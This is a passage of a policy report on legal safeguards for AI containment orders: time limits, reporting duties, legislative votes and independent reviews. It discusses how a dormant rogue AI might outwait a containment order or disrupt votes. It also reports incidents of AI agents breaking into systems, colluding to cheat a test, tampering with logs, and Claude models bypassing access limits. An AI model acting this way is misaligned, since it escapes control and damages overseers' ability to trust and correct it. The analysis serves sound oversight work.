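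The critics challenge the assumption that emergencies are short. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, asks what happens if the minority that can end the emergency is in denial about the threat. After six or seven months, 21 per cent of legislators could end powers that the other 79 per cent still thought necessary. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, call the scheme "short when it needs to be long" and suggest that a lasting threat may call for narrow but constant power.

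A dormant AI makes this objection stronger. Ackerman (2004) argued in *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, that people become better able to judge the risk as time passes without another major attack. With a hidden system, quiet months would reassure legislators but give them little evidence about the risk. The blocking minority could grow because people had lost interest, even though the danger was about the same.

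Ackerman's scheme also makes it harder to declare a new emergency soon after one lapses. If an emergency lapses when 80 per cent support was required, a new one needs 80 per cent at first, 70 per cent after two months, and progressively less after that. This stops a government from letting an emergency lapse and declaring it again by a simple majority. A rogue AI that had waited for the lapse could benefit from the higher threshold, although legislators would probably reach it after an open attack.

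He designed this scheme for threats that a government will survive. Terrorists might kill many people, he argued, but they could not take over the state, so the greater danger was a government that stayed too strong for too long. For a threat to the state's existence, he thought even a nearly unlimited grant of power might be plausible. His rising majorities therefore suit an AI incident that is destructive but does not threaten the state's existence. Officials may not know early on whether they face that kind of incident or a worse one.

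Cole argues that different powers need different time limits, with soldiers allowed on the streets for a much shorter time than other measures. Ackerman answered that legislators should vote on the whole package at once, because voters lose track of who is responsible when there are many separate votes. For AI, Cole's argument is stronger, since a single vote would have the same fault as the all-or-nothing votes on Britain's Coronavirus Act. Separate limits could be based on how hard the harm is to stop, which Stix and colleagues grade separately from its severity, so a severe incident that engineers can stop quickly would not need a long order.

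Cole also raised the problem that officials can avoid a strict law by using a looser one. After 11 September 2001, Congress gave the attorney general a new power to detain foreign terrorism suspects, with court review. More than two years later, he had never used it but had detained over 5,000 foreign nationals under older laws. Ackerman agreed and said a new emergency law should repeal enough of the older powers to make officials use it. An AI containment law would have to treat export controls the same way, or officials could repeat the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

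Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, a response to Ackerman's later book on the subject, argues that if Ackerman's diagnosis is right, his remedy cannot work. If legislators panic after every attack, they may also vote to remove the limits, and Ackerman conceded that Congress could repeal his scheme or legislate around it. Putting the required majorities in a constitution would make that harder, and South Africa has done so. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once, for up to three months, by simple majority, but later extensions need 60 per cent. This is still a weak check when one party is dominant. After the 1999 election, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to reach 60 per cent alone.

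A hard maximum is stricter, because no majority can extend it. In Poland the president can declare a state of emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, by 60 days. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, and according to Ackerman, none of the roughly 90 dictators appointed over 300 years stayed past the limit. Ackerman still thinks Poland's rule is a mistake. If the emergency lasts past day 150, the government has to choose between leaving people unprotected and breaking the law, and once it has broken one law it may break others.

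A hard maximum is also the easiest limit for a dormant AI to exploit, because the end date is certain, whereas officials may or may not extend a renewable order. Hard maximums are probably best suited to measures that a society could not endure for long anyway, such as cutting power to a whole region, provided that officials can fall back on something milder when the time runs out.

### Stepping down instead of letting go

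The most useful idea for the dormancy problem may be to replace a severe order with a milder one when it expires, and leave full release for later. Gruetzemacher gives the example of restoring power while keeping networks, including people's own devices, disconnected. He argues that recovery can then begin even if a system has survived, although recovery will be slower and more painful.

In the invented example, a milder measure might cost $100 million a day and avert $18 billion of the $20 billion in damage. Full containment would then cost an extra $900 million a day to avert an extra $2 billion, so it is worth having only if the chance that the AI has survived is above 45 per cent. At 20 per cent, officials should already have switched to the milder measure, which is worth keeping until the chance falls below about 0.6 per cent. If the system is hidden, the chance would take 189 quiet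 days to fall that far, but the total cost would be $19 billion, compared with $78 billion for 78 days of full containment.

The result depends heavily on how well the milder measure works. If it prevented only half the damage, full containment would be worth keeping until the chance that the AI was still running fell to 9 per cent. An AI that had prepared for the milder measure might make it even less useful. Measures that impose little burden also tend to linger, as America's terror alerts did, so the milder order needs its own end date.

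Easing containment in stages also lets officials test for a hidden system. They could reconnect one closely monitored area first and see whether anything becomes active. More aggressively, they could announce a false release to try to trick the system into revealing itself. Ackerman would forbid governments to spread deliberate falsehoods at any time, and especially in an emergency, because legislators voting on renewal need accurate information. A real but partial release avoids that problem. A hidden system might still wait for everything to reopen, so a trial that detects nothing would be modest evidence at best that no system is running.

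### When nobody can decide

An emergency may stop the people responsible from meeting, and containment might cut off their phones and email. Germany's constitution provides for a joint committee of members from both houses of parliament, which can act if parliament cannot convene. A containment law would need a similar substitute body, small enough to gather in one building. Its members should confirm one another's identity in person, since a capable AI system could imitate a minister's voice or forge a message.

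The law must also settle whether containment continues or ends if nobody decides. The argument for ending it by default is that the people who want containment have the strongest reason to arrange a vote. Congress has ignored its duty to review national emergencies, and Ackerman points out that the emergencies stay in force when it does. If they lapsed instead, he argues, presidents would demand a vote. Gersen recalls that the US Constitution applies such a rule even to the army, by limiting its funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because it would force Congress to debate the matter and vote in public.

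The argument for continuing containment is that a mistaken release may be impossible to reverse, while a mistaken extension usually wastes money and time. A contained system could also escape in minutes, whereas an army does not disband within hours of a missed vote. Ending containment when no vote is held would give a rogue system a reason to disrupt the vote, but continuing it would give officials who like the power a reason not to hold one. Germany's "state of defence", which covers armed attack, continues until both houses vote to end it, and Ackerman considers this a mistake. Some international measures also continue until a vote ends them, so a single veto can keep them in force.

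A better rule would depend on why there was no decision. If legislators could meet and did not approve a renewal, the order should end, and a milder measure should replace it where the law allows one. If they could not meet, the substitute body should be able to grant one short extension after a judge confirms that the legislators could not meet. If that body cannot meet either, the existing measure could continue for a fixed number of hours before a milder one replaces it.

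Equipment also needs a default. Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit-breakers to disconnect a system if someone tampers with the breaker itself, which is sensible for a single facility. He also raises the possibility of protocols that would trigger the most severe shutdown if the people controlling the infrastructure cannot be reached. That goes too far, because an ordinary communications failure could then black out hospitals and water systems. Losing contact with those in charge is a reason to keep the current measure in place for a few hours rather than escalate.

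## Do reporting duties and legislative votes restrain emergency powers?

A duty to report ensures that legislators know about a containment order and can vote on it. It can also restrain officials by making them come up with written reasons, which government lawyers will usually want to read before the report is sent. The deadline for a vote can run from the date of the report. Courts can also compare the stated reasons with the evidence. In 2019, the US Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because it found the government's stated reason contrived.

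A report has much less effect if the people who receive it are unable or unwilling to act on it. The US War Powers Resolution is the best-known attempt to tie a report to a deadline, and presidents have found ways around it for half a century.

### How the War Powers Resolution works

Congress passed the resolution on 7 November 1973, over President Nixon's veto. The Congressional Research Service traces it to concern after the Vietnam War that presidents were using the armed forces without authorization. The law has four steps:

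1. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where they are clearly about to begin, must report to Congress within 48 hours. The report gives the reasons, the legal authority and the expected scope and length of the operation.
2. The report starts a 60-day clock. If the president doesn't send one, the clock starts when it was due.
3. By day 60 the president must stop using the forces, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the deadline, or cannot meet because of an armed attack.
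4. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

This design is strong on paper because Congress can end an operation by doing nothing, but presidents have avoided acknowledging that the time limit is running. The law requires reports on three kinds of deployment, including sending combat-equipped troops to a foreign country, but only a report of actual or imminent hostilities starts the time limit. Most presidents therefore don't specify which kind they are reporting. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Methodology* counts more than 120 reports up to July 2025 and notes that very few cite a specific section. Only one, Gerald Ford's report on the rescue of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, cited the hostilities provision, and by then the fighting was over.

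Leaving out the section number should make no legal difference, since the clock also runs from the date a report was due. But a court would have to enforce the deadline, and Defense One (2026) describes federal judges as uninterested in such cases, especially when members of Congress bring them. In 1999 the United States bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo for 78 days. President Clinton's lawyers later argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by paying for it, although the resolution says that funding counts as authorization only if the law providing it says so. An appeals court dismissed a suit by members of Congress without deciding who was right.

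American forces began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011. President Obama reported this two days later, so the 60 days allowed by the War Powers Resolution ran out on 20 May. The operation continued, and in June his administration argued that it did not amount to "hostilities". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that American forces were mostly supporting allies, faced little danger, were unlikely to be drawn into a bigger war and were using limited force. American drones were still firing missiles at Libyan targets at the time. According to press reports, senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had disagreed with Koh's view.

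On 24 June the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the Libya operation. The same day it voted 238 to 180 against cutting off most of the operation's funding. Under the War Powers Resolution, the refusal to authorize should have been enough to end the operation, but it continued until the end of October.

### Stopping the clock over Iran

American attacks in the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*, President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, which put the deadline at 1 May. He ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, and on 1 May he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated". Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) reports that his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already suggested to senators that the clock could "pause or stop" during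 a ceasefire.

Democrats answered that the United States was still blockading Iran by sea and that a blockade is a form of hostilities. *Letter to OLC* (2026), which Senator Kelly's office sent to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in June, adds that both sides had kept using lethal force despite the ceasefire. On 7 May, six days after the deadline, American aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An official told Axios that the strikes neither restarted the war nor broke the ceasefire.

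The force of the 60-day limit depends on whether a ceasefire pauses the clock or resets it. By 7 April Trump had used 36 days. If the clock had paused, he would have had 24 days left when fighting resumed. If it reset, he would get another 60, and Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reports that the administration planned to treat the ceasefire as a reset. Under that reading, a president could fight for 59 days, stop briefly and start again without ever needing a vote.

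Officials could use the same tactic with containment by issuing back-to-back orders, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did with trading suspensions. They could also replace a shutdown with a severe slowdown and argue that it did not count as containment. A statute should therefore define containment by its effect on the service and add up all the days a system has been restricted because of the same threat. The clock should start when the restriction does, even if no one has reported it.

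*Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) argues that the War Powers Resolution has failed. PBS's *Congress hasn't officially declared war since WWII* largely agrees, noting that attempts in 2026 to restrain Trump over Venezuela and Iran did not pass. That is a fair description of how wars end, but the resolution's 60-day deadline has still had some effect. In October 1983, Ronald Reagan accepted an 18-month limit on keeping marines in Lebanon in return for authorization from Congress, although he disputed that he needed it. The deadline may also have kept some operations short, but nobody can observe how long they would have lasted without it.

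The reports can be useful even when the deadline fails. According to Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*, the lawyer Tess Bridgeman noted that the administration's report at the 60-day mark openly acknowledged that hostilities had begun on 28 February. That made it much harder to argue, as the government had over Libya, that the opening attacks were not hostilities. But a report comes too late to restrain an operation that lasts one night. The National Constitution Center's *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context* records that Trump also reported to Congress after the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and after the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A four-hour shutdown of a cloud provider would likewise be over before most legislators had read about it.

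Reporting duties may work better for AI than military history suggests. Legislators hesitate to cut off money for troops who are already fighting, and judges usually find that members of Congress lack standing to sue because they have suffered no personal injury. A cloud company ordered to shut down would clearly have such an injury. If the statute set a deadline, a court would be much more likely to enforce it for that company than to order a president to end a war.

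### Votes that need the president's signature

Under the National Emergencies Act, legislators have to act if they want to end a national emergency. The 1976 version let Congress do so by a majority vote in each house, which the president could not veto. Each house also had to meet every six months to consider such a vote.

The Supreme Court made the first of these rules unworkable in the deportation case *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the immigration service let him remain. The House overruled that decision by resolution, using a power that Congress had reserved in immigration law. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice White warned in dissent that the ruling would undermine similar provisions in nearly 200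 statutes.

In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that the president can veto a resolution ending an emergency. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force. The War Powers Resolution still says Congress can order troops home without the president's signature, but most lawyers think that provision is invalid because it bypasses the veto.

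The change decided the outcome in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended the emergency. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both houses passed another resolution that autumn, and he vetoed it too.

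*Chadha* doesn't fully explain Congress's inaction, though. Congress held no vote on ending an emergency before the ruling, when a simple majority would have been enough, and held none for decades afterwards. An American company argued that sanctions on Nicaragua had lapsed because Congress had skipped its six-monthly review. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1987, so skipping the review has no legal consequence. No resolution under the act ended an emergency until April 2023, when Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency, which President Biden was already planning to end the following month.

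Legislators can also help a president avoid the votes. The act fast-tracks resolutions to end an emergency, with deadlines counted in calendar days. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. The rule protected Republican members from an awkward vote. Either house could suspend the deadlines in a containment law the same way, since each controls its own procedure.

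Congress must review each emergency, and the president must tell Congress every six months how much the government has spent because of it. Compliance is easiest to see for sanctions, because the main sanctions law has its own reporting duty and the Treasury usually combines the two reports in one document. It is harder to check for other emergencies, because the National Emergencies Act does not require the president to publish the spending reports. The act also sets no penalty for missing one.

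Even a report filed on time can be uninformative. The sanctions reports often give a figure that is mostly staff pay, because the act requires only the government's spending to be reported, not the costs to anyone else. A report on a containment order that followed this model would include the engineers' overtime but omit the costs to hospitals. Reports on containment orders should at least state which services went offline, for how long, and whether officials think the order worked.

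After *Chadha*, Congress's one good option is to make the power lapse unless both houses approve it within a set time. Members of both parties have for years proposed such a rule for national emergencies, usually with a limit of about 30 days. The War Powers Resolution already has a similar rule, which suggests that AI legislation would also need someone with the right to enforce the limit in court.

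### Evidence from other countries

The American cases cannot show whether legislatures elsewhere do better, so researchers have compared many countries. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. This increase is relative, so a usual risk of, say, 4 per cent a year would rise to 7 per cent, and most emergencies would still pass without democratic decline.

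The study gives reason to worry about states of emergency, but it can't show that they cause the damage to democracy. A war or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy directly. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a convenient first step. Researchers can adjust for crises they can measure, but they can't measure a leader's intentions nearly as well.

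About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt scored these provisions on features such as who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and which extra powers the government gains. In *More Power to Government = More People Killed?* (2018), they compared deaths from natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity, and found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers.

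They had not expected this result, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext for increasing their power. Another possibility is that countries with weak public services also tend to write constitutions with strong presidents, in which case changing the constitution would not save lives. Either way, the result undercuts the assumption that more executive power necessarily makes the response more effective.

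Covid-19 offered a better comparison in one respect, because nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2021) surveyed 106 countries and found that legislatures, courts and regional governments had imposed real checks in many of them. The paper responds to scholars, including Vermeule, who think that legislatures and courts can do little to restrain an executive in a crisis.

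The survey shows that checks can operate during an emergency, which matters for AI because officials will say there is no time for them. It provides less evidence of how much difference the checks made. In April 2020, for example, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service could not go on tracking the phones of infected people without a statute. The Knesset passed one that summer, and the tracking resumed with more rules. This could count as a check in a survey even though people who wanted the tracking to stop would consider it a failure.

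None of the three studies isolates the effect of a duty to report. Countries that make ministers report to parliament usually also have independent courts, a free press and elections that ministers can lose, and any of these could be what restrains them. The studies also concern powers over a whole population for months at a time. A six-hour order against one data centre is far less likely to damage a democracy, though a standing power to switch off communications could do so if officials used it against opponents.

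### Deadlines for AI companies

Lawmakers have made more progress on getting AI companies to report incidents to the government than on getting the government to report its response.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter main deadline of 72 hours, although legislators amended it to follow California's law closely.

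The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, signed by most of the leading developers, sets deadlines for these reports according to the harm. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine companies that break these parts of the act.

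Britain's cyber-security bill would require even faster reporting, according to the minister's speech in Westminster Brief. Organisations would have 24 hours to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, and 72 hours to send a full report. Data centres and large IT suppliers would also have to warn customers likely to be harmed by an incident. But the duty falls on providers of essential and digital services, so it might not cover a company that only develops models.

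The table applies each deadline to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff realised the agents were theirs. It assumes each law was in force and covered the incident.

| Rules | Deadline for this kind of incident | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| UK bill | 24 hours, then a full report by 72 hours | 21 July, then 23 July |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 25 July |
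| SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August |

The AI Kill Switch Act would also have given OpenAI until 4 August to report. Even the fastest report would have arrived eight days after the break-in ended, because all these deadlines start when the company notices a problem or decides that it has one. A shorter deadline cannot make up for slow detection, and it may discourage companies from looking closely for problems. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by requiring monitoring, or by starting the deadline when a company should reasonably have known of the problem.

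Which incidents must be reported may matter more than how quickly. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July break-in caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents' creation of administrator accounts might qualify, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not. The European code names cyberattacks, although the act behind it may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the break-in. SB 53 does apply to unreleased models, so each law covers some of what the other misses.

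Requiring companies to report every odd thing a model does would bury the few reports that matter. A two-stage system avoids some of this. The company quickly sends a short notice, for which the threshold is low, and sends a detailed account only if the regulator asks or the incident proves serious. For containment, the first notice needs to include little more than which system is involved, where it is running and whether the company can stop it.

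These laws give legislators and the public much less information than they give officials. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary once a year. Withholding the reports protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses. But legislators deciding whether to renew a containment power could have only the annual summary, unless the statute gave them access to the reports.

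### Who would see a secret direction?

The conflict between reporting and national security also came up in Parliament in February 2026. Clause 43 of the British cyber-security bill lets a minister direct providers of essential services to act against a threat to their systems, for example by removing an intruder or disabling equipment. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026), the minister must lay a copy of each direction before Parliament, but may leave out sensitive details, and need not lay it at all if that would be contrary to national security.

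Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman on technology, wanted secret directions to go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who can see classified material. In the debate of 10 February, transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), he asked how MPs would know that a direction existed if the government published nothing. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, said that general parliamentary scrutiny was the best way to ensure accountability. Spencer then asked him to confirm that somebody in Parliament could examine even directions redacted for security reasons. Narayan answered "Yes", according to the official record, which Spencer read out two weeks later in a sitting transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026).

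Narayan was more cautious in a letter on 19 February, writing that directions would normally go to Parliament and that, where secrecy prevented this, alternatives "could be used", such as private reading rooms or briefings for individual shadow ministers. Spencer objected on 24 February that "will" is different from "could", and asked how the minister might clarify his answer or correct the record. The objection was fair, because under the letter the minister who gave a secret direction would decide whether anyone outside the government saw it.

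Clause 44 creates a further problem because it lets a direction override a company's other legal duties. Narayan explained that a direction could tell a company not to report a security risk while fixing it, so that attackers did not find out. That is sensible for a weakness that nobody else has discovered yet, but an order to contain an AI agent could also suspend the 24-hour reporting rule, and customers might not be warned either.

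The government's later amendments on vendor-related directions partly answer Spencer's question about how MPs would know. The annual report to Parliament must include the number of directions given, and the version in UK Parliament's September list has no security exception for that number. If the minister had published notices of three directions but the report gave a total of five, MPs would know to ask about the other two. The amendments do not extend this count to directions under clause 43, though doing so would take very little effort.

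In October, peers defeated the government on a call for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose, Martin reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). The bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Showing secret orders to a small committee is probably the best available compromise, but American experience suggests that access alone is not enough. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a White House briefing on secret surveillance. He sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. He put a copy in a safe, and the programme continued.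 Legislators who review an AI containment order would face harder technical questions than he did. They would need their own engineers with security clearance, and a date after which the order would become public unless a judge agreed to keep it secret.

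## What makes a review after an emergency independent and useful?

A report to the legislature normally comes from the officials who gave the order, and they have little reason to call it a mistake. An after-action review has someone else judge whether it was. Such reviews are common after plane crashes and terrorist attacks, and some have changed the law. Others ended early because the government dismissed the reviewers.

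### Three questions

Reviewers of a containment order can ask what the AI system did, whether the response worked, and whether officials were right to use the power. Engineers can answer the first question mostly from logs. The second also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the response. In July 2026, for example, the break-in at Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI disabled the repositories its agents were using as a message board. Disabling them therefore can't have stopped that break-in, though it may have prevented another.

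Whether an order was justified depends on what officials knew when they gave it. In the earlier example, officials were right to order containment on a 20 per cent chance that a rogue system was running. In four out of five such cases there would be no rogue system, but the order would still have been justified. A reckless order may also happen to contain a real one. So reviewers need the estimates that officials wrote down before they knew the result, and a record of the milder options they rejected.

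Most AI proposals address the first question at most. The audit in the AI Kill Switch Act checks whether the company obeyed, and the post-mortem in new clause 12 examines the data centre's operator. The recommendations by Somani and colleagues cover detection, escalation and containment, but do not include a review of the government's response. Canada's emergency law, by contrast, requires an inquiry every time the government uses it.

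The outside inquiry into the July incident had the same narrow focus. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research learned from a total of six days at OpenAI. The three investigators found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board, and that within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test.

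Accounts differ on the period the investigators covered. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that OpenAI had defined it as 7 to 13 July, as Fortune also reported, but Wijk and colleagues list 26 June to 13 July. The longer period includes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. But the investigators were studying the agents, so they did not review the staff who made that decision.

### Four reviewers compared

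The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, is the usual model for an AI incident board. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because its investigators often have to criticise that department's agencies. It can subpoena documents and testimony. Its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide their mistakes.

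The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do the same for hacking. According to MeriTalk, the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 after an executive order, and the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, managed and funded it. Its members were officials and industry experts, but it had no subpoena power and was not established by statute. It finished three reports, on a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, on the gang of young extortionists Lapsus$, and on a Chinese theft of American officials' email from Microsoft.

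The Microsoft report, published in April 2024, was the most impressive. The board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had also published a theory of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, and had left it online for months after realising it had no evidence for it. The company corrected the post after the board repeatedly asked about it. So a board without subpoena power can get results, at least from a company that sells a great deal to the government.

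The board found it harder to review the government. The executive order told the board to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that had reached several federal departments. The board began with Log4j instead and never reviewed SolarWinds. Officials said that others had already studied the campaign, but a review would also have had to examine the performance of CISA, the agency that ran the board.

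The board ended in January 2025, when the acting homeland security secretary dismissed every member in a memo, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. SC Media reports that this halted the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a large Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that the department's AI Safety and Security Board also lost all its members. Several senators asked that May for the cyber board to be reinstated, according to Senator Warner's office (2025), but the department does not appear to have appointed anyone since.

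The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reported in 2014 on the bulk collection of phone records, had a firmer legal basis. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, and it reviews counter-terrorism powers, including secret ones. In the same week of January 2025, the White House asked its three Democratic members to resign. The president then dismissed those who stayed, which left one member and no quorum. A judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

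Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a single lawyer, usually part-time, with a high security clearance. The reviewer has no legal power to demand evidence and is appointed by the home secretary for a renewable term. This makes the position formally weak, but police and intelligence agencies have generally shown reviewers what they asked for.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Power to compel evidence | Protection from dismissal | Duty to publish |
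|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | President, with Senate approval | Subpoena | Five-year terms; dismissal only for cause | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland security secretary | None | None | No firm duty, though it published all three reports |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | President, with Senate approval | Access to agencies' records; must ask the attorney general to subpoena anyone else | Six-year terms; no express protection | Yes, except for classified material |
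| Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | Home secretary | None | None beyond the appointment's terms | Minister must lay reports before Parliament |

The NTSB's protection against dismissal, the strongest in the table, is now doubtful. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, despite the rule that members can be removed only for cause. That month the Supreme Court let him keep members of two other agencies with similar protection out of office while they sued. An American reviewer of AI containment orders might therefore be safer inside the legislature, like the government's auditors at the Government Accountability Office. The British reviewer depends more on custom, which has worked so far but would not stop a determined minister.

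### What happened to their advice

Independence doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a review's recommendations. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began calling for equipment that automatically stops a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress adopted the recommendation for many lines in 2008, 39 years after the Connecticut collision and a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. The railways finished installing the equipment in 2020.

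The privacy board has had one major success and one major failure in Congress. It recommended ending bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended it the following year. In 2023 a majority of its members recommended requiring officials to get a court's approval to search for Americans' messages in a database of intercepted foreign communications. An amendment requiring warrants for most such searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie in April 2024, and Congress renewed the surveillance programme without it.

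British reviewers have a similar record. David Anderson, then the reviewer, examined bulk surveillance in 2016 with a small security-cleared team. He recommended only that a panel of independent technical experts advise on how technology was changing these powers, and Parliament put the panel into law that year. But ministers did not act on his earlier advice to narrow the legal definition of terrorism, which covers some attempts merely to influence a government.

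Recommendations can also lapse after a government has carried them out. CSC 2.0 (2025), which tracks the proposals of a cyber-defence commission that Congress created, found that nearly a quarter of those fully implemented had since lost that status. It attributes this partly to staff turnover and changes of priority between presidents.

Legislators are more likely to act on a reviewer's advice when they have to make a decision anyway, as they did over phone records in 2015. Molloy and colleagues recommend that the law itself require an independent reviewer's report before a renewal vote. They also distinguish monitoring, which gathers data while a law operates, from the review that later uses the data. For AI, officials would need to record each order's effects from the first hour, because hospitals are unlikely to reconstruct a year later which appointments they cancelled. A containment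 law could also require a written response to the reviewer's recommendations by a deadline, just as the transportation secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing within 90 days.

### What research on debriefs can and cannot tell us

Psychologists have studied a much smaller kind of after-action review, in which a team discusses a task it has just done. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples, with 2,136 participants in total. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, so a typical participant who had a debrief did better than about 75 per cent of those who had none. Keiser and Arthur (2021) found an improvement of 0.79 standard deviations in a larger meta-analysis of 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals.

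These are large effects for meetings that often last less than half an hour. They support holding a debrief for the engineers and duty officers within days of every containment order and every exercise.

Studies of debriefs give little evidence on whether a review holds a minister to account. Participants mostly had a shared goal, soon repeated a similar task, and received a score that showed whether they had improved. A government may issue a containment order once in ten years, and nobody scores it. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also included only sessions meant to help people learn, not sessions meant to judge them. Officials have good reason to say less in a review if they could lose their jobs over their answers.

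A containment law should separate the responders' debrief from the formal review. Responders could speak freely in a confidential debrief, and a reviewer who took no part in it could collect documents and question whoever gave the order. The reviewer should still be able to get the underlying facts, or officials would use the debrief to hide anything embarrassing.

### Keep the model as well as the logs

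AI companies have begun publishing their own reviews. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

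Anthropic's account is useful because outsiders might otherwise never have heard of these cases. But the company did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The agencies concerned can check that for their own systems, and Anthropic briefed the White House, but other readers have to rely on the company's judgement.

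An earlier case shows how much a first account can change. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company described these as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation because it now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on.

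The company changed its mind partly by running the models again. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. With logs alone, investigators would have had only the model's own written explanation. Saved weights let them repeat the incident with one thing changed.

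Officials containing an AI system should store one copy offline under seal before deleting the rest, which is mostly the right thing to do with a hostile system. They should also keep the software and tools the model was using, since the weights alone may not reproduce what happened. Logs need protection too, because the July agents tried to tamper with theirs. The safest arrangement is to send logs continuously to a machine that the AI system cannot write to or erase.

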